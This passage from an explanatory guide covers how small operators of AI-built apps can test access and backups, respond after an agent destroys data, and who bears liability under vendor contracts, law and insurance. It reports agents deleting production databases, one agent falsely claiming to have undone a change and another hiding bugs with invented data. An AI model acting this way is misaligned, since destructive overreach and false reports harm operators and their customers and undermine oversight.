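For the second-customer check, she creates two fake families at two fake schools. She logs in as the first, opens a booking and copies the page's address. In a private browser window, she logs in as the second family and pastes the address. The application should not show the booking. She then tries the same address without logging in, and repeats both tests with invoices, children's details and anything a parent can download. This takes perhaps ten minutes, and she should do it after any release that affects accounts or adds a new kind of record.

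If the booking appears, she has found a serious fault, but if it doesn't, she knows only that those pages are safe. This check might well have found nothing at Moltbook, where the data leaked through the database's own address. Supabase's built-in advisor covers part of this gap. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build web applications, lists the advisor among the tools an agent can use and gives missing row-level security rules as an example of what it reports. She should read the advisor's notices on Supabase's website instead of asking the agent for a summary.

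The advisor can flag a table that has no rules, but a table's rules can still let in the wrong people. An engineer can repeat Wiz's test on the operator's site by sending requests with only the public key and checking what comes back. If the application holds children's details, it is worth paying an engineer for an hour to do this.

Koul and colleagues also suggest asking the AI to act as an attacker and try to break into what it has just built. They say this consistently finds problems that ordinary prompts miss, especially with permissions and exposed data. Any problem it finds is worth fixing, but a clean result is weaker evidence because the operator is again relying on the agent's own report.

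Monitoring services regularly open a page from their own computers and send a text message if it fails. The teacher should have the service open the class timetable instead of the home page, since the home page can load even when the database is unreachable. This might have alerted her to the outage before the school did. She should keep the monitoring account's password from the agent so that it can't change or silence the alarm, and trigger a test alarm to check that the message reaches her phone.

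The most useful sign of partial damage is an unusual change in a number the operator already knows. If she normally gets 40 bookings on a Tuesday and has only three by six o'clock, something is wrong even if every page loads. She can check the number of paid bookings independently on the payment company's website.

### Testing a backup

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the report relied on unnamed sources. They said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The premiere was about five weeks away, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026).

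The broadcaster, TV4, denied that AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. TV4's account is the better supported of the two accounts because it comes from a named executive and an investigation. Neither describes the technical skill of whoever deleted the edit.

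The backup would have mattered just as much if the agent had been at fault. The raw footage survived, so the editors could edit the series again, but the premiere moved to 2027. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone had tried to restore from the backup beforehand. A trial restore is the usual way to discover a backup failure while the original still exists.

The swimming teacher can run a trial in an afternoon. Just before the nightly backup, she writes down a few numbers from the live application: how many families it holds, how many children are on next Tuesday's register, and how much the schools took in payments last month. The next day she has the agent or an engineer restore the backup to a new, empty database and connect the staging copy of the application to it. She then logs in to the staging copy and compares the numbers. She should also open one record from the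 first month of business and one from the previous afternoon, because a partial backup may contain only the old records or only the new ones.

The restored copy contains real parents' addresses, so someone must first switch off its emails and payments, or it may send reminders to hundreds of families or charge them twice. The operator must also confirm that the agent hasn't connected the copy to the live database, because the numbers would then match whether or not the restore worked. She can check by adding a fake booking to the live application that morning, which should not appear in the restored copy.

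She should note how long the whole process took, because her schools would be without bookings for roughly that long after a real loss. She should then delete the copy, because the families' details could leak from it too.

A restore test also shows how far back her copies go, which matters most for silent failures. If her host keeps seven daily backups and she discovers only ten days after the deletion that the 2024 payments are missing, all seven backups were made too late to include them. A monthly copy kept for a year would still contain the payments.

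### What to do first after damage

An operator who finds her database empty will want to type "everything is gone, fix it". The agent is then likely to start changing things, when the best chance of recovery may depend on nothing changing. A safer order is:

1. Stop the agent. She should interrupt it in the coding tool and close any other sessions, including any that run on the vendor's servers. Its explanation can wait. A command that has already reached the hosting company may still finish, so closing the laptop is not enough.
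2. Revoke its tokens on the hosting company's website. Another session or a scheduled job could still use them. If the application shares a token with the agent, the site will go down too, but an hour offline costs less than further deletions.
3. Contact the host. She should give the database's name, the time of the damage and what she saw, and ask the staff to preserve every copy they hold, including any that customers can't see.
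4. Restore before repairing. The backup should go into a new database, with the damaged one left as it is. She compares the numbers, as in the trial, and only then lets the application use the restored copy.

Contacting the hosting company early matters because copies of deleted data expire. Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, and an operator who spends the weekend trying to fix the problem with her agent could use up most of that time. Neither the dashboard nor the agent reliably shows which copies still exist. Jer Crane and Alexey Grigorev both got their data back from copies they had not been able to see, which their hosting companies' staff found.

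Restoring the data first helps prevent double bookings. An agent told to repair the site can recreate the missing tables, which stops the error messages but leaves the tables empty. A Tuesday class with 14 children then appears to have 14 free places, and parents start to book them. By evening the teacher has two sets of bookings for the same places and has to decide which families to turn away. Taking the booking page offline until the restore is finished avoids this.

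A restored copy will also lack every change made since the last backup. If the backup ran at 2 a.m. and the damage happened at 3:50 p.m., nearly 14 hours of bookings will be missing. Some may survive in the damaged database, which is one reason to leave it alone. An engineer can copy those into the restored database, and the teacher can rebuild the rest from payment records and confirmation emails.

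Exposed data calls for a different response, because restoring a backup doesn't undo the exposure. The operator should first close the access, taking the whole site offline if necessary. On Supabase, switching on row-level security for a table without adding any rules blocks all requests made with the public key. This will probably break parts of the application, but it protects the records while someone writes proper rules. The operator should then replace every token stored in the exposed tables and have someone outside test again after each fix, as Wiz did with Moltbook.

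She should also ask the host for its access logs straight away and save a copy, since hosts usually keep them for a limited time. The logs may be the only evidence of whether anyone read the records, and she will need them to work out which customers she has to notify.

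## Who is blamed and who pays when an agent causes damage

After a serious loss, a non-expert operator, such as a swimming teacher, will want to know whose fault it was and whether anyone will compensate her. The party that caused the harm, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, and the party that pays for it can all be different.

Several parties contributed to the deletion at PocketOS. The agent chose to delete a volume, Jer Crane had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and Railway's API carried out the request at once. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* stresses the overly broad, long-lived credentials. It treats the AI as an amplifier, since a person would have made the same mistakes much more slowly.

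Railway could probably have prevented the loss most easily, by delaying deletions made through its API, as it began to do within days of the incident. The delay protects every customer, including those who would never have discovered the danger themselves. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called such a party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that it should generally bear the loss, because it then has a reason to prevent the next accident.

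Most of the harm fell on Crane's company and on the car rental firms that had to rebuild their bookings by hand. The rental firms had chosen neither the agent nor the host. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a smaller application that lost its entire Supabase database while Google's coding tool Antigravity was trying to fix a login problem. The owner, who had only a few active clients, was also recovering their information by hand. The owner's technical skill is unknown.

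### Operators, vendors and tools

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, makes the person running an agent responsible for its access. In *Designing agentic loops* (2025), he advised giving agents credentials for test or staging environments, where any damage stays contained, and setting a tight budget for any credential that can be used to spend money.

The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, criticised Crane on similar grounds. It argued that PocketOS should have found out what its token could do, kept the token out of the code, and stored backups with a second provider. It doubted that an API should ask for confirmation before deleting data, and compared APIs to a table saw, which is dangerous but safe when used correctly. It also blamed Railway for its coarse token permissions and for deleting backups along with the data, and called the loss systemic.

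The Daily WTF generally advises people to understand their tools, and to consider that a tool too complicated to understand may be too complicated to trust. The swimming teacher could follow that advice only by giving up her business or hiring someone to run it. The advice is hard even for experts to follow, since Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and still did not know that his host would delete his snapshots along with his database.

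A fairer standard would expect the teacher to guard against the general danger, but not to foresee the specific one. She could not have known that a shadow database gets wiped, but she did know that she was approving commands she couldn't read and that thirty schools depended on the result. A landlord in Britain doesn't have to understand a gas boiler, but must have a registered engineer check it every year. Although nobody has set up an equivalent check for small applications, the teacher can still pay an engineer for an hour and keep a copy of her data where the agent can't reach it, and she is partly to blame if she does neither.

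In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blamed the vendors for selling safety they did not deliver. He had paid for the most expensive model available and written safety rules for his project. He quoted Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and pointed out that, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted its service for connecting AI agents. He wanted vendors to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and to publish how quickly they can recover lost data. He wrote that he had contacted a lawyer.

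The Daily WTF replied that Cursor promises less in its documentation than Crane suggested. For other companies' tools, Cursor promises only that a person will approve each action, and users can switch that off. This is a reasonable answer to an experienced buyer who could have checked the details, but a weaker one to the swimming teacher, who has little to go on besides the vendor's own description. A company that advertises to people who cannot test its claims should expect them to believe them. Abdelwahab acknowledged that many of Railway's users now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than Railway designed its platform for.

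Madden of Prisma goes further than Crane. He writes that database tools have for decades required users to know what they are doing, and that any data loss has been considered the user's fault. He thinks people should be able to delegate a database to an agent and expect it to keep the database safe. Madden was promoting a new product when he wrote this, but his criticism also covered the product's predecessors.

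Madden's argument is strongest for dangers that the operator could not have foreseen. The user whose Supabase database was emptied had approved broad access, but the harmful step was a comparison command with an unexpected side effect, which Prisma's designers knew about and could remove. The argument does less to excuse a founder who has no outside backup, because fixing one database tool would not protect her from other ways of losing data. Madden also leaves open who should pay, since a vendor can accept that its design was at fault without offering any money.

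### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming these people damages their reputation and protects the technology's.

Elish's first example is the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the substitute reading was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage and chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

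In her second example, an Air France flight in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread the situation and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault.

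Permission prompts put a non-expert in a similar position. The tool displays the command, the founder clicks "yes", and every part of the software has worked as designed. Railway used the same reasoning in its first account of the PocketOS deletion, explaining that the agent's request was authenticated and that the API had carried it out like any other.

Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six known massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and had traced the error to the manufacturer. Elish infers that the operator is most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. Data losses fit that pattern when founders post about them the day they happen.

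Unlike a pilot, the swimming teacher chose the tool herself, keeps the profits, and decided not to pay for an engineer. At Three Mile Island she would have been both the manager who postponed the repair and the operator who could not see the water level. It is fair to blame her for the manager's decisions, such as putting families' records on a system with no outside backup, but much less fair to blame her for approving a command that neither the tool nor the agent had explained.

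The AI Incident Database's entry on the emptied Supabase database lists the Reddit user as a deployer of the AI system and also lists users of such systems among those harmed.

The concept fits employees better than founders. Suppose the teacher hires an office assistant and tells him to use the agent to keep the application running. If he approves a migration that deletes the payment records, she may blame him, even though she chose the agent, set its access and gave him no way to check its work.

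Blame can affect what happens in court. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but the local police chief soon suggested that the safety driver might be at fault. Prosecutors declined in 2019 to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish also warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A founder who blames herself for clicking "yes" may never ask her host for a hidden copy of her data, or ask a lawyer whether she has a claim.

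### What the contracts provide

Vendors' terms largely determine who pays. An operator who uses Claude Code through one of Anthropic's individual plans accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Under these terms, she is responsible for all "Actions", which include what the software does on her behalf, and she agrees not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover access through an API key, require customers to evaluate whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses almost the same wording in its *Enterprise Terms of Service*.

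Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who lets the tool run code without confirmation takes on all the risks, including outages and data loss, and becomes solely responsible for testing and monitoring. The user also takes on all risks of relying on the AI's suggestions. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor added this second warning in June 2025.

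Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the user "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output", although most people building on the platform describe their roles as non-technical. Lovable charges for each AI action even if the result is wrong. The terms forbid uploading sensitive data, such as health records and payment card details, unless the customer's plan or a separate agreement allows it. If the swimming teacher had built her application there, uploading her folder of children's medical forms could have broken the contract.

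A contract can make a non-expert operator responsible for reviewing an agent's output even if she lacks the skill to do it. This review is hard for her, since even the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Anthropic, Cursor and Lovable provide their services "as is", without a warranty that they will work properly or suit the customer's purpose. Railway does the same for its enterprise customers. The table shows the most that Anthropic, Cursor and Railway would pay a customer whose claim succeeded.

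| Terms | Most the vendor would pay | Losses the vendor excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months of payments, or $100 if that is more | All damages, direct or indirect, as far as the law permits |
| Anthropic, commercial | 12 months of fees | Lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses |
| Cursor | Six months of payments, or $100 if that is more | Lost profits and other indirect losses |
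| Railway, enterprise | 12 months of payments | Lost data, lost revenue and interruptions |

The last row comes from Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). The agreement also makes the customer responsible for backups and warns against leaving Railway with the only copy of anything. Its limits do not apply to fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. A small firm would normally be on the standard plan, whose *Terms of Service* also cap damages and send disputes to arbitration.

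Anthropic promises to defend its commercial customers against claims that the model's output infringes a copyright or another intellectual property right, and its liability cap does not apply to that promise. It makes no similar promise about damaged databases. The intellectual property promise shows that a vendor can take on a large legal risk when doing so helps to sell the product.

The consumer terms also pass some risk back to the user. A teacher who builds a booking application with Claude agrees to cover Anthropic's costs, as far as the law allows, if a parent sues Anthropic over the application.

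### A $24,000 loss and a $120 claim

Suppose the agent deletes the live database and the newest surviving backup is three months old, so rebuilding the bookings takes 600 hours, as in the earlier example. The teacher pays temporary staff $25 an hour to do this, which comes to $15,000. She refunds one month's fee of $100 to each of her thirty schools, which costs $3,000. Five schools leave, and she loses $6,000 in fees from them over the next year. Her total loss is $24,000.

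She uses Claude Code on a $20-a-month plan. The consumer terms cap what she could recover at six months of payments or $100, whichever is greater, so she could recover at most $120, or 0.5% of her loss. On a $100-a-month plan, the cap would be $600, or 2.5%.

She might also have claims against other vendors. If she had paid $20 a month for Cursor too, its cap would add $120. If her host charged $20 a month and used the same 12-month formula as Railway's enterprise agreement, it would owe at most $240. The three claims together would come to at most $480, or 2% of the loss.

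She would probably not recover even $480. The caps limit what a liable vendor pays, but she would first have to prove that each vendor had broken a legal duty. The host's agreement also excludes losses like the lost data and the schools that left, which could defeat much of her claim. Anthropic's commercial terms require individual arbitration and bar customers from joining class actions, and few people would go to arbitration over $120.

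The limits in the terms are written to apply only as far as the law allows, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce unreasonable ones. A disclaimer also may not protect a seller who deceived a buyer, so if Crane's complaint about marketing reached court, the advertisements could matter as much as the terms. In the United States, though, courts generally leave purely financial losses between businesses to their contract.

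The swimming teacher can cap her liability in her contract with the schools. Without a cap, each school may be able to claim its full losses from her, while she can recover almost nothing from her vendors.

### Duties to customers

Data protection law gives the teacher duties to other people, regardless of her vendors' terms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to her if she serves schools in the EU. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction, so an agent that deletes a table of family records can cause a breach even if no stranger sees them.

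The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The swimming schools would normally be the controllers and the teacher their processor. If she also uses families' details for her own purposes, she is a controller for that use.

A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the teacher tells a school at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, the school's deadline is 5 p.m. on Friday. The school can send an incomplete report and add details later. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, as exposed medical forms might, the school also has to tell the families.

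The teacher therefore needs to contact the schools before she has worked out exactly what happened. She should tell them what kinds of data the breach involved, roughly how many families it affects, and what she has done about it. The access logs she saved from her host will help answer their questions. If she restores a deleted table within minutes and nobody suffers, the schools may not have to notify the authority, but they still have to record the breach.

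The GDPR also requires the teacher to have a written contract with any company that processes the data for her. Railway offers a standard data processing agreement that customers can sign online, but they have to know they need it. If her host fails in its data protection duties, she remains fully liable to the schools.

If the agent reads the live database, families' details can reach the model vendor. Anthropic's commercial terms include a data processing agreement and bar the company from training models on customers' content. Its consumer terms allow training unless users opt out, and in some cases even if they do. A consumer plan, though cheaper, is therefore a poor choice for an agent that works with real families' records.

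The duties vary outside Europe. Every US state requires notice of data breaches, but these laws mostly cover cases where unauthorized people obtain particular kinds of data, such as identity numbers, and would usually not apply to an accidental deletion.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if no one was careless. It expressly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person.

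The directive does little to help a founder who loses her database get around the caps. Only natural persons can claim, so a company cannot. The directive covers death, injury, damage to some property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. Lost income alone does not support a claim. The swimming teacher's bookings are professional data, so she could not use the directive to claim for their loss against the maker of the agent, the database tool or the host.

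The directive could, however, make the swimming teacher a defendant, because anyone who develops and sells software is a manufacturer, even if an AI wrote all the code. If the application's register shows teachers which children have epilepsy, a migration could silently empty that column. If a child then had a seizure in the water and help came too late because the warning was missing, the family could claim against the swimming teacher as the manufacturer of a defective product. They would have to show that the defect caused the injury, though the directive lets courts presume some of this when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain.

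Someone who sells an application could not defend herself by showing that it was safe when she first sold it if the defect came from a later update under her control. The maker of a faulty component may be liable alongside her. Courts have yet to decide whether an agent that wrote a faulty migration counts as a component.

Families could also claim for the loss of private data, such as their own videos of a child's first lengths stored in the application. This would not cover the school's register, which would be professional data.

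### A US proposal to make developers liable

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

The draft addresses one of the problems in the PocketOS case, where an agent did something nobody had asked for and harmed rental firms that had never agreed to its maker's terms. Firms like those, or the swimming teacher's schools, look more like third parties than the operator does. An operator who instructed the agent and accepted the vendor's terms might recover nothing, but she could benefit indirectly if her customers could claim from the model's developer instead of from her.

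A rule like this would also make the model developer pay for accidents that somebody else could have prevented more cheaply. The developer did not design Railway's tokens or decide how long Railway waits before deleting a volume. A court would still have to divide the cost among the developer, the host and the operator.

### Whether insurance pays

Some business insurance now excludes losses caused by AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, released optional wording that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude claims arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

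An older exclusion may matter more for a lost database. The standard US general liability policy does not treat electronic data as tangible property, and it excludes damages for losing or corrupting that data. The swimming teacher's policy probably would not have paid for her missing bookings even before insurers worried about AI.

Cyber insurance is more likely to cover them, but policy wording varies widely. Some policies pay only after a security failure such as a hack, and an agent using a token that its owner gave it is not clearly an intruder. Others also cover accidental deletion or system failures. A separate professional liability policy may cover claims from the schools, though Berkley designed its exclusion partly for such policies.

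Before buying a policy, the teacher should ask the insurer to say in writing whether it would pay to restore data that her AI agent deleted by mistake, with no hacker involved. She should also ask whether it would pay a school's claim for lost income, and whether any exclusion mentions AI.

The teacher also needs to fill in the application form carefully. Insurers commonly ask about backups and login security, and a customer who gives a wrong answer can lose cover. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. If the form asks whether she tests her backups, she should base her answer on a restore she has carried out, not on her agent's assurance.

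## What vendors learn from operators who cannot judge the work

Vendors' contracts leave most of the cost of an agent's mistakes with the operator, so the threat of a lawsuit gives vendors little reason to prevent those mistakes. The threat of losing customers might be a stronger incentive. If customers abandon companies whose agents delete databases, a vendor has to make its agents behave well to stay in business, even where no law requires it.

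Anthropic's founders make a version of this argument. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said that "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, which summarizes a WIRED article). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has presented Anthropic as the company most committed to safety. Fortune (2026) reported that this reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. It also suggested that talking so much about AI's dangers might be part of the problem. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* likewise says the focus on safety has helped the company win over large businesses.

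In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that software buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones, so they would not pay more for the secure ones. He also argued that vendors racing for market share did best by releasing early and fixing security later.

The two views differ mainly over what customers can see. A bank that buys an agent has security staff who can test it, but the swimming teacher can punish a vendor only for failures she notices. A vendor that fixes only those failures may wrongly come to believe its agent is safe.

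### Credence goods

Economists had already distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before paying, such as the colour of a dress, from those she discovers by using the product, such as the taste of tinned fish. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after normal use unless she pays for more information. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

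An agent's work is partly a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The teacher can judge the new waiting list by clicking through it, but she can't tell that way whether the migration left families' records open to strangers. Any rating she gives the agent's work will therefore reflect how well the waiting list works, not whether the records are secure.

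Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer brought together the theory of such markets in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). A seller who both diagnoses the problem and fixes it can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work never done. In their basic model, competition can keep sellers honest only if customers are alike and each stays with the seller who made the diagnosis. Either the customer must also be able to verify what work the seller did, or the seller must be liable for work that falls short. If neither holds, the seller earns most by doing the cheap job and charging for the expensive one.

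The teacher has little of either protection. She cannot see whether the agent set up a complete backup, and her contract caps the vendor's liability at a small fraction of her loss. Even a vendor with no intention of cheating her has a weak incentive to improve, because spending a million dollars to make its agent better at backups gains no sales from customers who can't tell the difference. A trial restore helps because it lets her check the backup.

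Agents can also do too much. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services on Microsoft Azure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a set-up that should have cost about $30. The paper does not say how experienced the developer was.

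That money went to Microsoft rather than Anthropic, so carelessness explains the choice better than greed. But a vendor that sells both the agent and the hosting can make money when its agent picks an oversized database. Replit, Bolt and Lovable all launched their own databases in 2025 to earn recurring revenue from running applications, according to Asplund in *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY*. There is no evidence that any vendor encourages its agent to oversize databases, but a non-expert customer would struggle to notice.

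### How a bad experience reaches the vendor

A customer's bad experience can improve an agent only if the customer notices the harm, traces it to the agent, and then reports it or leaves. The vendor then has to diagnose the cause correctly and decide to act. Each of these steps is less reliable when the customer is inexperienced.

Whether operators notice a problem often depends on whether they can check what the agent says it did. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer told Claude Code to add new code to a live system without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have reversed the change, but the developer could see it was still there. The teacher would have noticed that her site was down, but would probably have believed the agent had restored the file.

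When the teacher does notice damage, it could have several causes. If two children are missing from Tuesday's register, she may suspect the school, a parent who cancelled, or her own typing. The agent may also have made dozens of changes since the register was last right. A programmer can search the history of those changes, but the teacher would probably ask the agent whether it caused the problem.

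Then she has to decide whom to tell. The model, the coding tool, the database software and the hosting may come from four companies, and she doesn't know whose product failed. It is easiest to complain only to the agent, which repairs the symptom.

Leaving a vendor is harder for the operator than canceling most subscriptions, because her application and its data may be on the platform, and moving them takes skills she lacks. If she does leave, she can't tell which competitor has the safer agent and will probably choose by price or reputation, so the business the old vendor loses won't reliably go to a better one.

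When a report does arrive, the vendor has to work out what went wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to determine whether the model or the software around it had caused the failures in 15 reports. They attributed nine to the model and six to the software, but call the result preliminary because public reports rarely include a record of what happened inside the tool. If the operator writes only "it deleted everything", the failure is even harder to diagnose.

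The vendor has to choose which problems to fix. It sees results within weeks when it prevents a common complaint, but may see none when it prevents damage that nobody complains about.

### An example with 1,000 failures

Suppose agents cause 1,000 harmful events, 200 of them loud and 800 silent. Customers notice 95% of the loud ones and 10% of the silent ones. They trace 80% of the loud failures they notice to the agent, but only 50% of the silent ones, because they usually notice those later. They report 30% of the failures they trace, loud or silent. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

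| | Loud | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| Traced to the agent | 152 | 40 | 192 |
| Reported | 45.6 | 12 | 57.6 |

The vendor receives about 58 reports, and 79% of them concern loud failures, which make up only 20% of the harmful events.

A vendor that sets its priorities by complaints will make poor choices here. Halving the loud failures would cut complaints by 40% and harmful events by 10%, while halving the silent failures would cut complaints by 10% and harmful events by 40%. A team that has to reduce complaints by the end of the quarter would work on the loud failures.

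It could also reduce complaints without preventing any harm. If 100 of the loud failures became silent, reports would fall from about 58 to 36, but there would still be 1,000 harmful events. Replit's agent did something like this in 2025 when it hid bugs with invented data.

Helping customers notice failures can also make a vendor's agent look worse. If a vendor gave customers a warning tool that raised the share of silent failures they noticed from 10% to 50%, reports would nearly double, from about 58 to 106, even though the agent was no worse than before.

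### Issue trackers, support threads and viral posts

Many coding tools have a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where users can report problems. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 of these reports, called issues, from the pages of 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three AI models narrowed them down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures. They rated 326 of those (60%) high or critical in severity.

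The most common failures were visible to users. In 40% of the confirmed issues, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 25% it had destroyed something. Only 41 issues, or 7.5%, involved insecure code or practices, whereas researchers who examined the code of vibe-coded applications found broken access control in 64% of them. The two figures measure different things in different populations, but the large gap suggests that people rarely report flaws they haven't seen. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent visible, severe failures.

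Reports on GitHub also come disproportionately from people who program. The swimming teacher may have no account there, and the study does not sort its reports by the writer's skill.

Trends in the tracker are hard to interpret too. Reported cases of agents losing track of earlier instructions or the project's state fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Newer models that can hold more text at once may have solved part of the problem, but users don't consistently record which version they had. Vendors can look up the version in their own records, but outsiders can't tell whether the agents improved or people stopped reporting.

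Vendors can respond more to publicity than to the failure itself. Railway's staff knew eleven days before the PocketOS deletion that another customer had lost a production volume through the same API command, but the company changed the command only after Jer Crane's post had spread widely. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, an employee told sungkhum that Railway's dashboard had been delaying deletions for some time, so the company already had the safer method when the first customer lost their data.

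Two cases are too few to prove that the publicity caused the change, and Railway may have had other reasons for acting. But if vendors respond faster to viral posts, they will learn most from founders with an audience and a dramatic story. Readers can also draw the wrong lesson from such posts. One commenter in the same thread assured other customers that they should be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

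Vendors receive far more ratings, but users usually submit them too early. A user who rates a session right after it ends gives a silent failure the same score as a success.

Cancellations come later, and customers usually give no reason. If the teacher's schools leave after a data loss and she closes her business, the vendor sees another $20 subscription end, just as it does when people finish a project or lose interest. Asplund describes building applications as a high-churn business. Many users also pay nothing. Supabase has nearly 10 million registered developers but only about 250,000 paying customers, so most people who leave do not reduce its revenue.

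### Incident registries

Incident registries collect failures from many companies, so a vendor can learn from accidents that its own customers never had. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, including news reports, security advisories and court records. Merging duplicates left 487 records, covering disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record links to a source and distinguishes actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible.

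The full registry includes 92 failures without an attacker, but some involve robots and other machines that don't use generative AI. In 336 records, a generative AI system took the harmful or potentially harmful action itself. Security researchers and others had responsibly disclosed 164 of these, only two of which had caused real harm. Another 38 were failures without an attacker, and 34 of those had already harmed someone.

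The difference probably exists because companies pay researchers to find weaknesses that an attacker could use, often before anyone exploits them. Hardly anyone is employed to search other people's systems for backups that won't restore, so such failures mostly enter the registry after they have caused a loss.

The registry cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Its counts also depend heavily on who publishes. One independent security site supplied 75 of the 336 records. A campaign with thousands of victims would still count as one record. People seldom report safeguards that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources don't establish how any safeguard performed. The registry's coding scheme has no field for the operator's skill. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it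 an interest in how people see the risk.

Vendors can use the registry to find gaps in their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a test of 1,054 cases that each contain instructions planted by an attacker. A vendor could train its agent to pass every case and still learn nothing about whether the agent would delete a customer's database while trying to help.

### Revenue at Replit and Lovable

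Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025. If customers punished bad behaviour, such a well-publicised failure might slow a vendor's growth. Asplund reports that Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, put Replit's annualised revenue at $525 million in April 2026, up 1,775% in a year. That implies about $28 million in April 2025, three months before the deletion.

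In May 2025 Semafor reported that an employee of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, had scanned 1,645 applications built with Lovable and found that 170 exposed personal data. Lovable's annualised revenue still grew from $100 million in July 2025 to more than $400 million in March 2026, according to *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Sacra put it at $500 million in May 2026.

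Growth then seems to have slowed. *'Still day zero'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Lovable's revenue was nearing $600 million on 12 August. It had reached that figure by 24 September, and on 19 November the company's head of growth still gave it as "over $600 million" (Verna, 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*). Lovable had therefore added about $100 million in under three months to mid-August and perhaps very little in the next three, although "over $600 million" could mean well above that figure.

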